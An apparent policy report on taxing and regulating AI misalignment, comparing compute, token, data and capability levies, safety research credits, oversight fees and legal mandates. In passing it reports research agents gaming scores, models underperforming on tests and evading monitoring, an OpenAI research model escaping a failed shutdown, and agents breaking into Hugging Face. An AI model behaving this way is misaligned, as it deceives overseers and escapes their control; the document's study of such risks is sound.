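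Recent evidence suggests that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, which weakens the case for a compute levy. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. His colleague Sam McCandlish, quoted by 机器之心, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. A levy that began at 10²⁶ operations would have missed these models, even though some of them advanced the frontier.

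A levy without a threshold would shrink over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer that paid a $60 million levy on the training compute for some level of capability this year would pay $10 million for the same capability next year. The government would have to keep raising the rate to collect the same amount for that capability.

This evidence is weaker against a levy on all the compute used for research, because finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

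(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, halving research compute while keeping the same labor would slow progress by about 27 percent. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for growth in research compute, and that this favors restricting research compute. The model's exponents are assumptions, but the general point is plausible, and Kaplan also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A levy on research compute could therefore slow development by making companies do less research, but it would not favor aligned systems.

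A narrower base, the compute a company uses for capabilities research, would come closer to meeting the criterion. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute among uses and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 4 percent for other research, such as safety. They want to cap the capabilities share, not tax it, but the same disclosures could support a levy. If the company spent $10 billion on compute, a 10 percent levy on the capabilities share would cost it $640 million, and it could reduce that amount by moving compute from capabilities research to safety research.

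Moving compute into serving customers would also lower the levy. Most of the compute goes there in Larsen and Dean's example of a company that has shifted its priorities. Capabilities research falls to 19 percent, the customers' share rises from 19 to 51 percent, and other research gets only 11 percent. The company would then owe a levy of $190 million. It would also gain by relabeling its work, for example by counting preference training as safety research.

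#### Tokens

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, or fragment of text. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for research into a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that sold $1 of tokens would owe the government $0.10. The surcharge would apply only to final use, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. AI companies with revenue below some threshold would also be exempt.

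Irwin and colleagues want to replace tax revenue that governments may lose if AI takes over people's work. A token tax has an advantage for that purpose because the money goes to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies or data centers would get a share.

Enforcement is the hard part, because only the developer sees the whole process that produces an answer. It can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways, and a reasoning model also produces hidden tokens that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues give the job of checking to the cloud company that runs the model:

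1. The cloud company first compares the reported number of tokens with its own records.
2. If it can't verify the number, it applies a standard charge based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, auditors get access to the model's inner workings.

They concede that the first two steps are unsolved technical problems, so for now auditors would need the third, which is intrusive. A company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers would escape all three. Irwin and colleagues suggest looking into an international register of advanced chips to find such companies. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on tokens sold does not cover the work of developing a model.

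A token levy, like a compute levy, would charge aligned models more when alignment requires more output. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one, a levy on every token produced doubles. Reasoning at greater length so that people can check the model's work would also raise the levy. With the exemption for business use, the levy would not cover many of the agents that work unsupervised inside companies.

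Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens are a steadier tax base than compute. If a developer halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a tax on operations falls by half, while a fixed charge per token stays the same. But they propose charging a percentage of the price, so if competition passes the saving on to customers, the token tax also falls by half.

#### Training data

A data levy could charge developers for each item they train on. Faivre and Cen discuss it as a response to developers using writers' and artists' work without paying for it, with possible exemptions for companies that pay creators or disclose their sources. Ramzanali lists model makers, online platforms and data brokers as possible taxpayers. The AI company that profits from the data may pay little if the levy falls on whoever collects it, but taxing the AI company instead gives the collector no direct reason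 to change.

Data has probably contributed more to recent progress than most people proposing compute limits assume. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on public data sets from 2019 to 2025, combined with the published methods of each year. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score twelvefold, while better methods cut it 3.7-fold. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model and fairly easy tests, so the ratio may differ for commercial models. Part of the gain from data came from better ways of selecting text, which a charge per item would not cover. The charge might even speed up improvements in selection, since developers who pay for each item have more reason to keep only the useful ones.

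How much alignment work adds to a developer's levy depends on the method. If the levy covers only material made by people, a developer can add synthetic stories about well-behaved AI systems without paying more. But it would have to pay the levy on the answers and rankings that people produce to teach a model how to behave. A government could exempt those, but that would give companies another boundary to dispute.

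#### Profits

A tax on profits has little effect on alignment. If a developer can deduct its alignment spending, the federal corporate tax of 21 percent reduces a $30 million alignment tax to $23.7 million after tax. It reduces the extra profit from the unaligned version in the same proportion, so whichever version was more profitable before the tax is still more profitable after it.

A levy on profits would also miss some of the companies concerned. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, so they pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali. The profits go to companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, which sell the infrastructure and distribute the products. Faivre and Cen see some use for taxes on unusually high profits, which would take money from the companies that gain most from very large models, but they acknowledge that such taxes don't distinguish good uses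 of a model from bad ones. An international company can also report its profits in a country with lower taxes.

#### Advances beyond the frontier

A government worried about the most powerful systems could charge only for progress beyond the best model already available. If the best existing model has a capability score of *F* and a new one scores *C*, the levy would be *k*(*C* − *F*) when *C* is larger than *F*, where *k* is the charge per point. Developers that only caught up with the best existing model would pay nothing. The case for this base is that nobody has experience with the risks of a model more capable than any before it.

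A levy on capability would depend on how officials measure it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss (a model's error in predicting text before any further training) and other measurements. Labs would not cross each limit until they understood and could monitor their models well enough. A levy could use the same measurements, though Pachocki did not propose one.

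Kaplan's reply, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), explains why loss would be a bad basis for a levy. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. At $100 million a point, OpenAI would have owed $1.55 billion for o1's improvement over GPT-4o under a levy based on the index, and almost nothing under one based on loss. GPT-4.5 would have looked more advanced than o3 because it had a lower loss, though it scored 137 on the index and o3 scored 149.

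Loss is also very easy to manipulate. Kaplan points out that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the final model. And since loss covers only the first stage of training, a limit on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. A levy on loss could therefore make AI systems less aligned than they would be without one.

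Basing the levy on an index of finished models would avoid some of these problems, but a developer could still have its model underperform in the tests, or keep it in-house. Companies would also have a reason to wait, since the others could follow the first to advance without paying, and that might slow the race a little. A leading developer would pay the same however well aligned its model was, and a developer just behind the frontier would owe nothing even if its model cheated in half its runs.

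Kaplan also suggests tracking a model's overall capability after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most promising basis for a levy, because a developer could reduce the charge by making its models easier to oversee, which is part of what alignment is meant to achieve.

### Lower rates for better-aligned systems

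A government can also keep a simple tax base and charge well-aligned systems a lower rate. Faivre and Cen describe exemptions or reductions for companies whose systems do well on chosen benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy. The levy would then meet the criterion, because a developer could pay less by improving its system.

The rate has to be high enough to affect decisions about alignment. The unaligned product costs $50 million to run, so with a 20 percent levy on that cost, a full exemption for the aligned version would be worth $10 million. Alignment costs $30 million in total, so the levy would have to be 60 percent for the exemption to cover it. A small charge on electricity with a discount for safe systems would change few of these decisions, even if the benchmarks were perfect.

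A levy on tokens could work the same way. Irwin and colleagues already favor different rates for different model families, to allow for differences in how the models split up text. If each model's rate equaled its *M*, a percentage charge on tokens would come to *R* × *M* for any system sold by the token, except on the sales that Irwin and colleagues exempt.

Benchmark exemptions also require officials to measure alignment, which is difficult. Faivre and Cen call these exemptions fragile because a company might pass the formal test while changing little about the underlying risk, and they want officials to update the tests and watch for gaming. Exemptions still have an advantage over *T* = *R* × *M* because officials need only a few categories, such as pass and fail. If the tests prove worthless, the government still has a working tax on compute or tokens, though it would no longer encourage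 alignment.

### What American tax proposals aim at

None of the 34 taxes Ramzanali lists is a charge on misalignment. They cover data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and general reforms such as a wealth tax. Besides revenue, Ramzanali's reasons for taxing AI include making data centers bear their local costs, discouraging layoffs and limiting the power of large companies.

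Current political proposals have similar aims. The stock-based tax in Senator Sanders's bill would start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly's plan, as Faivre and Cen summarize it, would use contributions from technology companies to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on the energy data centers use, along with a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax, to pay for health care, jobs and education, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

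Roll Call reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to tax tokens, and that Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, would tax tokens from commercial uses of AI to fund apprenticeships. Among Republicans, Senator Mike Rounds objected that a tax would slow American AI development and send it elsewhere, while Senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad".

A provision that advanced in the Senate in November 2026 comes closer to charging companies for harm to outsiders. It would make AI companies and data center developers pay for the power and grid improvements their facilities need. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that senators voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on the much broader energy bill that contains it. The harm here is higher electricity bills for neighbors, and a data center would owe the same amount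 whether the model it runs is well aligned or cheats.

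## Tax credits and earmarked revenue for safety research

The government could fund safety research, or officials who test models before release, with a levy that doesn't depend on how a model behaves. But raising money and changing behavior call for different levies, because a levy on misalignment brings in less money as it reduces misalignment.

In the game with two developers, each gains 15 by leaving alignment out, so a levy on unaligned systems raises the most money when it is just below 15, too low to change either developer's behavior. A levy of 14 per system brings in 28, and both developers still leave alignment out. At 16, both align and the government collects nothing.

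With more developers, the revenue falls gradually. Suppose ten companies face alignment taxes of $10 million, $20 million and so on up to $100 million, and each aligns its system if the levy is at least that high. At a levy of $50 million, five companies align their systems and the other five pay $250 million in total. At $80 million the revenue is $160 million, and at $100 million it is zero. If each unaligned system does $100 million of harm, the Pigouvian rate is $100 million, so a levy at that rate raises no money.

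Leike warned that methods that work on current models will eventually stop working, so safety research has to continue even while developers are behaving well. The research also depends on experienced staff, whom a laboratory can't dismiss in a good year and rehire after the next accident. These are reasons for a government not to accept falling revenue on the assumption that aligned systems need less research.

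A steady research budget needs a broader base. Faivre and Cen suggest that a levy meant to pay for oversight could fall on whatever makes the oversight necessary, such as the compute used to train leading models. The rate only has to cover the cost of the work, so it doesn't have to match the harm. If AI companies had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise $100 million. A company with revenue of $10 billion would pay $10 million however well aligned its systems were, so the levy would change almost no decisions about alignment.

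### A credit for safety research

With a tax credit, the government gives up revenue to make safety research cheaper. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a 2025 memo from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent credit. To claim it, a company has to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before and publish the findings, leaving out details that would endanger security. The company also needs a published policy on how it will manage risks as its models improve. The memo lists eight fields of research, including alignment, protection against attacks, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. The credit would expire after ten years.

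If *Q* is this year's qualifying spending and *Q*₀ is last year's, then

credit = 0.25 × *Q* if *Q* > *Q*₀, and zero otherwise.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of an imaginary developer, Matrix, which has a pre-tax income of $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research, resulting in a figure of $10 million. Haykel describes this figure both as a credit and as income exempt from tax. At the 21 percent federal rate, Matrix would normally owe $210 million. A credit would cut that by $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income would save only $2.1 million.

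The details of a tax incentive matter as much as its headline rate. The table assumes that Matrix spent $30 million on qualifying research last year. It includes an alternative from the LessWrong post *Tax incentives for AI safety*, which sketches an extra 50 percent deduction for safety spending.

| Incentive for $40 million of research | Calculation | Tax saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit on all of it | 25% × $40m | $10m |
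| 25% credit on the increase | 25% × $10m | $2.5m |
| Exemption for $10m of income | 21% × $10m | $2.1m |
| Extra deduction of 50% | 21% × 50% × $40m | $4.2m |

Haykel says that requiring companies to spend more than they did last year makes the credit reward new research instead of subsidizing existing work. But his calculation applies the 25 percent credit to all the spending, so it still subsidizes existing work. A company that spent $40 million last year and planned to spend the same again would get nothing, but if it added one dollar, it could collect $10 million.

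Crediting only the increase removes this windfall but creates another problem. Suppose a company that plans to increase its research budget every year brings forward $10 million of spending. It gains $2.5 million of credit this year but loses the same amount next year, when its baseline is $10 million higher, so its only gain is receiving the money earlier. A baseline fixed at, say, the company's 2025 spending would avoid this, but it would become less meaningful as the company grew.

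A research credit also covers only part of the alignment tax, and it suits the cost of discovering a technique better than the cost of using one. In the earlier invented example, alignment training made up $9 million of the $30 million total. Even if all of it counted as research, a 25 percent credit would reduce the total by only $2.25 million.

The credit modestly expands the research a developer will pay for. In Jones's baseline case, a self-interested developer spends its first dollar on safety only if it expects to receive at least a third of the benefit. A 25 percent credit reduces the cost of that dollar to 75 cents, which lowers the threshold to a quarter of the benefit, so a developer that expects a tenth would still spend nothing.

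### Rewarding customers and taking benefits back

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining a research credit with incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and use the money for public safety work. They argue that incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) models its research credit on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. It argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit affected where they spent the next dollar. Hundreds of these drugs won approval in the following decades, but the law also gave their makers seven years of exclusive sales, so the approvals don't show how much the credit achieved alone. Drug companies also had to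 satisfy a regulator that each drug worked, and no comparable test exists for alignment research.

Arbel thinks that AI companies have a similar allocation problem. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023 to a team working on the alignment of very powerful systems. According to Arbel, it later gave the team only 1 to 2 percent. The company disbanded the team within a year. Leike, who had led it with a colleague, wrote on resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

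A 25 percent credit might not have fixed that shortage. Suppose a company spends $2 on an hour of processor time and expects $6 of value from using it to improve its next model. If it has no spare processors, it gives up that $6 when it assigns the hour to the safety team. The credit returns only a quarter of the $2, or 50 cents. Credits are likely to be more effective when a company can add compute or staff than when its safety and capability teams compete for a fixed supply.

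The incentive for customers would offset costs that a research credit does not. Arbel suggests, for example, a 10 percent tax credit on tokens from certified AI services. Certification would cover properties such as resistance to attack and to deceptive behavior, interpretable reasoning, and safeguards against misuse by autonomous agents. Foreign developers could qualify too, which would give them a reason to meet American standards. Arbel compares the credit to US tax advantages for energy-efficient appliances, which led manufacturers in Korea and Japan to redesign their products.

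If the aligned product in the earlier example had annual sales of $300 million, a 10 percent credit would be worth $30 million to its customers. That would cover the whole alignment tax if the developer could raise its price by the same amount. But the government would also pay customers of developers that already met the standard. It would give up $1 billion a year on $10 billion of such sales without making any model better aligned, though the credit might discourage those developers from letting their standards slip. The government would also need a reliable test, and Arbel accepts that nobody has a complete set of criteria yet. He would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

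The penalty in this scheme is recapture, which means repaying credits already received. If Matrix had received $10 million a year for five years and one of its systems then caused a serious accident, it could have to repay $50 million. Recapture would not penalize a developer that never claimed a credit. According to a review by the tax scholar Doron Narotzki, an earlier draft addressed this gap with tax surcharges on companies that create preventable risks. The surcharges and repayments would fund independent safety research and better benchmarks.

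Under this arrangement, the research budget would receive no new money in a year without accidents or violations, and it would receive the most after a disaster. Repayments could usefully add to a research fund, but they couldn't support permanent staff.

### Relabeled research and companies without profits

Arbel thinks the most serious objection to a subsidy is that safety research is hard to tell from capability research. He replies that AI companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so it would make little economic sense for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially since doing so would risk their reputations.

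This is a fair answer to the worry that companies will secretly spend safety money on capability. But a company can also profit by relabeling existing work, without diverting any money or changing what its engineers do. If it classified $400 million of existing preference training as alignment research, a 25 percent credit would be worth $100 million. Preference training does affect alignment, so the claim wouldn't be clearly false. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation is especially vulnerable to this kind of relabeling because it covers research on "effective human-AI interaction paradigms", which could describe a lot of ordinary product design.

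According to a summary on Arbel's website, the earlier draft relied on detailed documentation, emerging industry benchmarks, and the tax agency's experience in judging research claims. The draft proposed starting with broad categories of spending that officials could verify, such as testing models against attacks, and refining them later. Narotzki reports the draft's reasoning that waiting for perfect measures would only favor capability research. He also notes that tax officials may need extensive retraining or outside experts to judge claims about AI. Benchmarks would help only if they separated safety from capability, which several popular ones don't.

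Publication is a more promising check, because other researchers can read the results and judge whether the money paid for anything useful. But Arbel points out that a company that shares a breakthrough bears the cost of developing it, while its rivals can use it for free. He suggests patents that the owner must license to everyone on fair terms at modest rates. Without some payment of this kind, a company might publish its minor findings to qualify for the credit and keep the valuable ones to itself.

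Leading developers that make no profit have no tax bill for a credit to reduce. Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for such companies. With a refundable credit, the government pays the company in cash. With a tradeable one, the company might sell a $10 million credit to a profitable bank for $9 million. The Treasury would then lose $10 million to give the developer $9 million.

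A refundable credit is much like a grant that covers a quarter of the cost of whatever research the company chooses. An ordinary grant program could favor neglected problems and also fund universities, but officials would have to judge the proposals. The LessWrong post found more problems than benefits in a safety tax incentive and did not consider it promising. That judgment seems about right for a broad credit but too harsh for a narrow, refundable one with a fixed baseline.

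### Fees that pay for oversight

A government that wants a levy to fund safety work usually has to earmark the revenue, because otherwise the money goes into the general budget, where legislators can spend it on anything. Faivre and Cen point out that earmarking makes the purpose more secure but the budget less flexible. The earmarked purpose doesn't have to be related to the harm being taxed, so a tax on AI could pay for schools.

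Governments have earmarked tobacco revenue in two ways. California voters raised the state's tobacco taxes in 2016 and directed part of the money to programs that include lessons for schoolchildren on the dangers of tobacco. That revenue falls as people smoke less. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead charges tobacco companies user fees toward the cost of regulating them. The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 fixes the total in advance, at $712 million a year from fiscal 2019, and divides it among companies largely by market share. If cigarette sales fall by a tenth, the companies pay more per cigarette and the FDA receives the same amount.

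A fixed total would suit AI oversight for the same reason. The government could set a budget of $100 million and divide it among developers by revenue or compute. It could even give them a small incentive to align their systems by dividing the bill according to revenue times misalignment. If the budget is *B*, developer *i* would pay

*B* × *R*ᵢ*M*ᵢ ÷ (the sum of *R* × *M* over all developers).

Two developers with equal revenue and *M* values of 0.3 and 0.1 would pay $75 million and $25 million. If the first cut its *M* to 0.1, each would pay $50 million, and the government would still collect $100 million. This reconciles the two aims in principle, but the incentive is weak. The first developer saves $25 million, while under the full levy on revenue times misalignment, a company with $10 billion of revenue would save $2 billion for the same cut. If both developers halve their misalignment,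 neither pays any less. The scheme also brings back all the difficulties of measuring *M*, so a plain fee is the better choice for funding.

#### What the United States spends

The main US office for testing advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal 2026, with up to $10 million for the center, according to Faivre and Cen and the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. NIST requested $73 million for fiscal 2027, including money to expand the center. The center's $10 million maximum for 2026 equals the tax credit that Matrix would get for its $40 million of research.

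In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The fee of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of revenue would raise $100 million, the amount Obernolte proposed in his amendment.

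ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the US center's $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, which implies that Britain spends roughly $80 million a year. The American center, which has since changed its name to fit the administration's preferred term "super intelligence", also had problems that money alone wouldn't solve. In April 2026 it hired a director, who lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials said the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

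An earmarked fee would protect an AI safety research office from annual budget fights, but not from political control of its findings. If the fee rose automatically with industry sales, the office would also have a financial interest in the industry's growth. Setting the fee to raise a fixed total would avoid this. A legal duty to publish would do more for the office's independence than a larger budget.

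### Whether more money produces more alignment

Even a well-protected budget is useful only if it can buy progress. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers limits alignment work, with far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. If so, because training new researchers takes years, part of any new money would raise the pay of existing ones or move them between employers.

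AI systems that do research may relieve the shortage. Wen and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap between training this way and training on correct answers. Anthropic estimates that the agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including model training.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the earlier research, proposing ways to train a small model, testing them on several benchmarks and sharing their results. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or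 following instructions. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

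An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore costs $960, plus the cost of the processors used for training. With $10 million, a government could pay for about 67,000 hours of human research, or about 33 people working for a year. The same money could pay for about 450,000 hours of work by agents at the earlier study's rate of $22 an hour, which includes training.

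These prices weaken the case for subsidizing this kind of research inside AI companies. If a developer can find a way to reduce a known fault for a few thousand dollars, a 25 percent credit is worth perhaps a thousand and is unlikely to affect its decision. Applying the method to a commercial model may still cost a lot. Chen and colleagues made a start by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had used the same kind of audit to guide its work, so the score may be a weaker guide to how the model would behave elsewhere.

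The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that agents that pursue high scores more persistently could manipulate the tests. A public fund that paid for results would have to guard against such manipulation.

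All of this research began with a fault that someone already knew how to measure. Judging which new questions deserve attention is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed AI models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

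The experts' agreement was also limited, at only 53 percent before they discussed the proposals. It reached 77 percent after Baig and colleagues had them talk through their disagreements and kept only confident judgments about pairs with clearly different scores. An AI system wrote the proposals, and real applications might be easier to tell apart. Still, a grant committee should expect to make many close calls that another committee would decide differently. It could spread its money over several approaches and let reviewers confer before they decide.

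Public money would probably achieve more by paying for benchmarks that measure additional faults. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for methods that improve the scores, and people refine the results. A company gains little from building a benchmark that its rivals can use, and a government needs independent benchmarks to check companies' claims. The benchmarks in Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's scheme would meet this need if they were funded from a steadier source than penalties.

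Shared computing is another candidate for funding. The National AI Research Resource gives academic researchers access to computing and data, and the House committee that considered the center's budget also voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make it permanent. A university can afford the experiments on small models, which took about 30 minutes of training on a single processor. But Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only when agents work for days at a time, and studying those reliably may take many long runs. They worry that alignment research will then advance more slowly than capability research, which gets its feedback more easily.

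## Direct legal requirements and who bears their cost

A government can also order developers to do safety work at their own expense, so it doesn't have to raise the money. The type of mandate determines what officials have to check. A process duty requires a company to write and follow a safety plan. A performance standard requires its model to pass a stated test, and a spending minimum requires it to spend a certain share of its budget on safety. Under prior approval, a company may not train or release a model until a regulator agrees.

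### What each kind of mandate guarantees

SB 53, which California's governor signed on 29 September 2025, mainly imposes procedural duties on developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these developers must publish safety plans and transparency reports and report serious incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. A large developer must follow the plan it publishes, and the state can fine it if it doesn't.

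The company chooses most of those promises itself. It has to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't set a limit on that risk. A company with a modest plan can follow it fully and still release a badly misaligned model. It can also weaken a promise that turns out to be expensive, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) adds that rules written too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use, which is a good reason to begin with disclosure when nobody knows which precautions work, but a weaker one when a company knows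 what it ought to do and doesn't want to pay for it.

A performance standard specifies the result a developer must achieve. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill announced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. Compliance with such a rule depends heavily on its wording. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when a research model escaped in September 2026. The company would have satisfied a rule that only required it to have a shutdown mechanism, but it might well have failed one that required the mechanism to stop a live run within five minutes in an unannounced drill.

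A standard lets each company find the cheapest way to pass, but gives it no reason to do better. Suppose the law sets a maximum misalignment score of 0.2. A company with revenue of $10 billion gains nothing under the standard by lowering its score from 0.2 to 0.1, whereas a levy on revenue times misalignment would fall by $1 billion. Under either policy, the company could lower its score by training its model on the test.

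One variant requires stronger safeguards for stronger models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. But a developer could save money by getting a model classified at too low a level, for example by testing its dangerous abilities half-heartedly.

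#### Spending minimums

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors made the best-known call for a spending minimum in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), asking major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Lawmakers have not taken up this appeal, and the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws contain no such minimum.

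American health insurance shows how a legal minimum on spending can work. The Affordable Care Act requires insurers to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums on medical care and on improving its quality, and to refund customers if they spend less. Officials can check this fairly easily because hospitals bill insurers for care. A safety budget is harder to check, since the same engineers and processors may serve both safety and capability.

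If a company spends $900 million on capability research and $100 million on safety research, it has to add $350 million of safety research to bring safety to one-third of the total without cutting capability work. But if it can relabel about $233 million of preference training as safety research, it reaches one-third without changing what it does. A minimum therefore guarantees only that companies spend money on work they call safety. It also gives no credit for efficiency. The automated researchers reduced known faults for about $960 in model fees, which would barely have counted toward the requirement.

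Larsen and Dean's cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research is nearly the same rule in reverse. It is somewhat harder to satisfy with wasteful spending, because a company has to take processors away from capability work, but it still depends on an auditor who can tell the two kinds of research apart.

#### Approval and licences

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They write that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

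Requiring approval before release guarantees that someone outside the company can refuse before the public is exposed. Deciding what to refuse still requires a performance standard or a lot of trust in officials' judgment. A release rule also doesn't cover what happens before release, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have needed no approval because OpenAI was still testing them. And a company could win approval for one version of a model, then give it new tools or more inference compute without reapplying, unless the law specifies which changes require a new application. Approval can also be partial, since a regulator could require a limited trial release first.

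The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines a proposed federal framework, warns that a requirement of this kind is only as binding as the federal testing center's capacity allows. The framework relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to start from scratch. Because there are only about five frontier labs, the paper suggests, government assessors could be faster and more independent. That seems right for now, but a center with a budget of at most $10 million could not carry out the assessments.

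*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* describes a licence for AGI that combines approval with a performance standard. Konya and colleagues see harsher penalties as the licence's main advantage over their levy, since releasing a misaligned AGI would be a crime and not just unprofitable. The threat of prison may also deter executives who would give up all their company's revenue in levies for the chance to dominate a market later.

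They see two main drawbacks. A start-up would have to meet the same requirements as a massive corporation, and large companies could use the rules to keep out competitors. The licence would also work only on organizations that are subject to the regulator and want to survive, which might exclude states and open-source groups. They suggest a series of licences with higher alignment thresholds for more powerful models. This would ease the burden on start-ups with less powerful models, but not on those with more powerful models and little money.

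### The law in December 2026

The laws in the table below that are in force or due to take effect require companies to disclose risks, keep their own promises or, in Europe, reduce risk. No law in the table requires developers to show that a model meets a fixed standard of alignment.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main requirement | Does it require alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Test the most capable models and reduce systemic risks | Partly, with no fixed standard |
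| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Only what the company promises |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus registration | Only what the company promises |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From January 2027 | Similar, plus annual audits from 2028 | Only what the company promises |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | No |
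| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent evaluation, with power to block models | No binding standard |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | Depends on the criteria |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing and safety standards | Yes, if the standards cover it |

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. This goes further than disclosure, because a provider that accurately described a serious danger but did nothing about it would break the law.

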